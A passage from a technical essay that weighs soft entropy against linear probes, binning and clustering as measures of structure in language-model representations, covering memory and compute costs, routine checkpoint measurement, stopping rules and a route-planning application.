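| Negative | 0.394 | 0.095 | 0.394 | 0.116 |

The rows are almost identical, and the mutual information is only 0.0015 bits. In a wide layer with 100 reference points and the calibrated temperature, a feature that turned the vectors by the same angle, just under 6 degrees, would score at most about 0.02 bits, because the method hardly distinguishes directions that close together.

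Soft entropy can also detect information that a linear probe would miss. When the label was whether the signs of two coordinates matched, soft entropy could detect 0.26 bits of the 1 bit present. A linear probe would get nothing, for the same reason that the spy's reader could not decode the order.

A probe tests whether a particular kind of reader could recover a feature, while soft entropy shows whether the feature helps determine the general direction of the vectors. A probe is the better choice for finding out whether a network's vectors contain a fact at all, because a later layer could use a tiny shift as easily as the probe does. It is a poor guide to which features account for most of the layout, because a feature that accounts for almost none of it can still get a perfect score.

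Limiting a probe's weights makes it sensitive to the size of a shift. The probe in the example extracts 0.32 bits if no weight can exceed 10, and 0.99 bits if the limit is 100. The usable information in the same vectors thus depends heavily on this limit, which researchers often leave to their software's default settings.

Using both measures at each training checkpoint would help distinguish features that a network has just made readable from those that it has only made more prominent. If training made a feature more prominent by increasing the second coordinate from 0.05 to 1, the unrestricted probe would score 1 bit throughout, while the soft entropy estimate would rise from 0.0015 to 0.34 bits. If both scores rose from zero, the feature would be new to the vectors, at least in a form that a linear reader can use.

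## What the measurements cost and whether they can be routine

Measuring structure at every checkpoint, for several sets of labels, is practical only if each measurement is efficient. Conklin and colleagues say soft entropy is the only estimator they know of that is efficient enough for a large language model, because it needs little memory, runs fast and requires only one pass through the text. They are broadly right, though they make the wrong comparison in their argument about memory.

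### Memory

One example is OLMo2 32B, which has 64 layers and vectors with 5,120 coordinates. For one sequence of 512 tokens, the model computes about 168 million coordinates. One way to bin them is to replace each coordinate with a row of 50 entries that has a 1 for the bin it falls in and 0 for the others.

| For one sequence | Calculation | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| 50 bins per coordinate | 64 × 512 × 5,120 × 50 | 8.4 billion |
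| Soft entropy, 100 reference points | 64 × 512 × 100 | 3.3 million |

At two bytes per entry, the first takes about 17 gigabytes and the second about 7 megabytes.

A program can avoid building the larger table by working out which bin each coordinate falls in and adding 1 to a running count. The dimension-wise estimate of Conklin and Smith depends only on how often each bin occurs, so 64 × 5,120 × 50 ≈ 16 million counters are enough, however long the text is. Soft entropy needs 6,400 running totals, and either set fits easily in memory.

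Binning and soft entropy differ most in memory use when there are labels, because conditional entropy requires separate counts for each label. With 50,000 tokens as labels, binning needs about 820 billion counters, or 3.3 terabytes at four bytes each, while soft entropy needs 320 million, or 1.3 gigabytes. Since the dimension-wise estimate is an average over coordinates, binning could use only 100 randomly chosen coordinates per layer, but that would still take 16 billion counters.

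Long labels are a problem for soft entropy too. A sample of 10,000 sequences has up to 5.12 million positions, and if every position had a different three-token label, soft entropy would need 33 billion totals. Because the text is known in advance, a program can count how often each label occurs before it runs the model. When a label occurs only once, the program can calculate its entropy immediately and add it to a running sum, without keeping totals for that label.

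### One pass or two

Clustering needs no more counters than soft entropy if it uses the same number of cells. But k-means has to find the cluster centres before it can assign vectors to them, so the researcher must either save all the vectors from the first run or run the model again. For OLMo2 32B, Conklin and colleagues count 64 layers and 150 checkpoints, which makes 9,600 separate clusterings. Saving the vectors would take about 3.4 terabytes per checkpoint, or about 500 terabytes for all 150.

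Dimension-wise binning also needs two passes over the data if the lowest and highest values set the range of the bins. It needs only one when the range is known beforehand, as it is for tanh neurons, whose outputs always lie between −1 and 1. Soft entropy needs only one because its reference points and temperature depend on the layer's width, not on the data.

A pilot run reduces this advantage. A researcher could find the bin ranges or cluster centres from 500 of the 10,000 samples, which adds only 5% to the time spent running the model, although the clusterings still take time. Soft entropy also needs a pilot run if the researcher wants to subtract the average vector first.

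With soft entropy, the shares for every position and layer come to 33 billion numbers, or 66 gigabytes at two bytes each. That is small enough to save, so a researcher can try new labels later without running the model again.

### Running time

Conklin and colleagues ran their models on H100s, Nvidia processors widely used for AI. They give three approximate times for processing 10,000 samples, depending on model size.

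| Processors | Time | Processor-hours |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 minutes | 0.3 |
| 4 | 40 minutes | 2.7 |
| 8 | 70 minutes | 9.3 |

The whole study took about 3,600 processor-hours. If OLMo2 32B needed eight processors, its 150 checkpoints alone would account for about 1,400 of them.

Conklin and colleagues say that most of the computation is in the forward pass, when the model produces its vectors. Counting multiplications supports this. Comparing a token's vectors with 100 reference points at every layer takes 64 × 5,120 × 100 ≈ 33 million multiplications, while a model with 32 billion parameters needs roughly 32 billion to process the token, so the estimator adds about 0.1%.

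The reported times still look long. Counting both additions and multiplications, a forward pass over 5.12 million tokens takes about 3.3 × 10¹⁷ operations in a model of this size. An H100 can in theory do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so one processor working at full speed would finish in under six minutes. Real programs are always slower, but the gap between six processor-minutes and 560 suggests that much of the time is spent loading the model, moving vectors around and grouping them by label. A better program could probably take much less processor time.

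Even so, it would take too much computation to run at every training step, which was the ideal Conklin set in the thesis. The Pythia models trained on about 300 billion tokens in 143,000 steps, or 2.1 million tokens per step. Each measurement uses 5.12 million tokens, about 2.4 times as many. A forward pass takes roughly a third of the computation of a training step on the same text, so measuring at every step would increase the computation needed for training by about 80%. Measuring at every thousandth step would add less than 0.1%.

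A developer could also apply the estimator to the vectors that training computes anyway. Measuring at every step would then add almost no computation, but each step uses different text, so the scores would partly reflect changes in the mix of words. A sensible compromise would be to use training text for a rough continuous record and a fixed sample for important checkpoints.

### Compared with probes and benchmarks

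Conklin and colleagues give no running times for probes. The amount of computation depends mainly on the number of labels. For 20 labels, such as parts of speech, linear probes on all 64 layers have 5,120 × 20 × 64 ≈ 6.6 million weights. Training takes about three times as much computation as making a prediction, so one training pass through the vectors takes about 20 million multiplications per token, fewer than soft entropy requires. With 50,000 tokens as labels, the probes have 16 billion weights, and each training pass takes more computation than running the model.

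For small sets of labels, computing time is not a good reason to avoid probes. Repetition is a larger burden, because probes usually need several passes through the vectors and researchers have to choose a design and settings for them. Pimentel and colleagues trained 50 probes for every estimate they reported. Soft entropy requires fewer choices, though researchers still have to choose the number of points and the temperature.

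Conklin and colleagues also say that their measurement takes substantially less compute than running a suite of benchmarks. They give no figures for this either, but they give the sizes of some benchmarks. MMLU-Pro has more than 12,000 questions. If each question and answer took 1,000 tokens, the model would process 12 million tokens, more than twice as many as for the structure measurement. It would also have to write the answers one token at a time, which is much slower than reading a finished text. GPQA has only 448 questions, so on the same assumption it would take 0.45 million tokens, less than a tenth of the structure measurement. The claim is plausible for a whole suite but not for every benchmark in it.

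There are reasons besides cost to look inside the model. Bhatia (2026), in *Why the researchers at Cohere and Princeton think AI learns by forgetting*, reports an interview with Conklin and Tom Hosking, a co-author of the 2026 study. They ask how a developer could choose among 100 candidate models with identical benchmark scores. They also note that benchmark questions sometimes leak into training data, so a model can score well without having learned anything that transfers.

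Both problems are real, but there is not yet good evidence that structure scores solve them. The 2026 study judged performance only by benchmarks, so if benchmarks are unreliable, a correlation with them is weaker support for the structure score. A correlation across models with different benchmark scores also doesn't show that structure can distinguish models whose scores are equal. Testing that would require another measure of performance, such as people's ratings of the models in ordinary use.

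### What a routine measurement would look like

Every checkpoint should process the same text, in the same order and with the same tokenization. For single tokens, half of the 10,000 samples that Conklin and colleagues use would probably be enough, which would halve the compute.

The reference points should also stay the same at every checkpoint, because new ones would add random changes to the curve that are unrelated to training. But one fixed set may be poor at detecting a particular difference, so the whole curve is worth repeating with a few other sets. If a score rises on some curves and falls on others, the change is too small to interpret.

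Several checks would make the results much easier to trust, and most are cheap.

| Check | Problem it addresses | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Other sets of reference points | Chance effects of the random directions | About 0.1% of the forward pass per set |
| Several temperatures | A trend that exists at only one resolution | A new softmax on the same cosines |
| Shuffled labels | Scores inflated by rare labels | A second set of label totals |
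| Subtracting the average vector | A shared direction that hides differences | A short pilot run |
| An untrained model | Structure that comes from the architecture | One extra run for each design |

Comparison with an untrained model is especially important for token labels. Each token has its own starting vector, so even a transformer with random weights groups its representations by token to some extent, and only the difference from this baseline is due to training.

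Researchers should also keep the score for each layer. The estimator calculates these scores before averaging them, so keeping them requires no extra computation, and the average can hide differences between layers. A model whose layers all score 0.15 has the same average as one in which half the layers score 0.30 and the other half score 0.

Existing software covers only part of this. Conklin and colleagues have released the code for their study. The public code for the 2024 measures can train a model on CFQ, but Conklin and Smith say documentation for general entropy estimation is still to come. The algorithm is short enough for a programmer to write from the equations, but without a standard program, two teams could easily use different temperatures or weightings and publish scores that look comparable but aren't.

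### Stopping training and choosing checkpoints

Conklin and colleagues propose that a developer could stop pre-training when the model no longer gets closer to the line where expressivity equals complexity, or could pick the checkpoint with the highest optimality or preference information. They tested neither idea and left both to future work.

The stopping rule would have let the 7-billion-parameter OLMo2 model continue, because that model kept approaching the line for most of training. The 1-billion-parameter model began to oscillate and drift away from the line after the first phase, so the rule might have stopped it early in its 4 trillion tokens of training. Stopping then would have saved a great deal of computation, but it would have been a mistake if the model was still improving at its tasks. Anyone could check whether it was by running benchmarks on the public checkpoints.

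Learning-rate schedules also make early stopping difficult in practice. Developers usually plan in advance how the learning rate will fall, and much of the final improvement can come while it is falling. A model stopped halfway through that schedule therefore differs from one trained on a shorter schedule. A fair test would lower the learning rate once the stopping rule is met, then compare the result with a model that received the full training.

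The correlation of 0.52 between optimality and benchmark scores is weak support for using optimality to choose checkpoints, because it comes from 47 finished models of different sizes and designs. Within one training run, the checkpoint with the highest optimality may not be the best. Optimality is worth using only if choosing by it gives better checkpoints than choosing by the loss on the same text.

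The most promising use may be in tasks where ordinary validation data helps little. In the COGS experiments, for example, Conklin had to set aside a small part of the difficult test set to tune the training settings. A structure score that could be used for tuning without any difficult examples would be useful even if it were fairly rough. Testing this would take little compute, since COGS models are tiny by current standards.

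### Use outside language models

The clearest example of another group using soft entropy is the route-planning work of Zhang and colleagues. They chose it over binning and clustering because its estimates are smooth, it uses little memory, and it has no cluster centres to fit.

In the paper's main task, a network collects a reward at each stop it visits. One training method uses only the information about which of two routes is better. The paper's method also gives more weight to pairs of routes whose rewards differ more. Networks trained on problems with 100 stops and tested on problems with 500 collected an average reward of 35.7 with the first method and 74.9 with the paper's.

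They used mutual information with labels to look for an explanation. The first part of the network, which reads the problem, carried most information about fixed facts such as a stop's reward and its distance from the start. The part that builds the route carried more about changing facts, such as the remaining budget and the stops still possible. On the larger problems, the network trained on simple comparisons had much less information about the accumulated reward and the travel constraints, while the network trained with weighted comparisons kept it.

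This is a good use of the measures, because the labels correspond to what a route planner needs to track. A third network, trained directly on rewards, had about as much information about several labels as the weighted one, but its average reward was only 65.1. Tracking the constraints may be necessary for a good route, but it evidently isn't enough. Zhang and colleagues call their entropy analyses "purely observational" and suggest altering the representations to test whether they affect performance.

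### What a practitioner can learn

Conklin presents the approach as an account of an entire model, unlike work on individual attention heads or layers. A practitioner gets a few numbers for each checkpoint that measure how strongly the chosen labels organise the vectors. The practitioner can use them to detect that two training runs with similar losses have developed differently, or that a model separates contexts differently after a change in the training data.

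The scores do not show which components caused a change. If information about token pairs drops between two checkpoints, the layer scores can narrow down where it dropped, but they cannot show whether attention stopped bringing in the previous token or a later step overwrote that information. The scores also cover only the labels supplied, so a model could develop a serious fault in arithmetic without any change in its scores for tokens, pairs and triples.

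The measurements also don't show that the model uses the information. Barez and colleagues note that researchers used probes between 2016 and 2019 to catalogue much of the information present in networks, and they warn that deciding what its presence proves still takes care. The same caution applies to these measurements. If a score changes unexpectedly, the next step is to alter the representations at the layers where it changed and see whether the model's output changes too. This takes far more work than the measurement, so a score that takes little compute is most useful for choosing which checkpoints and layers to test this way.
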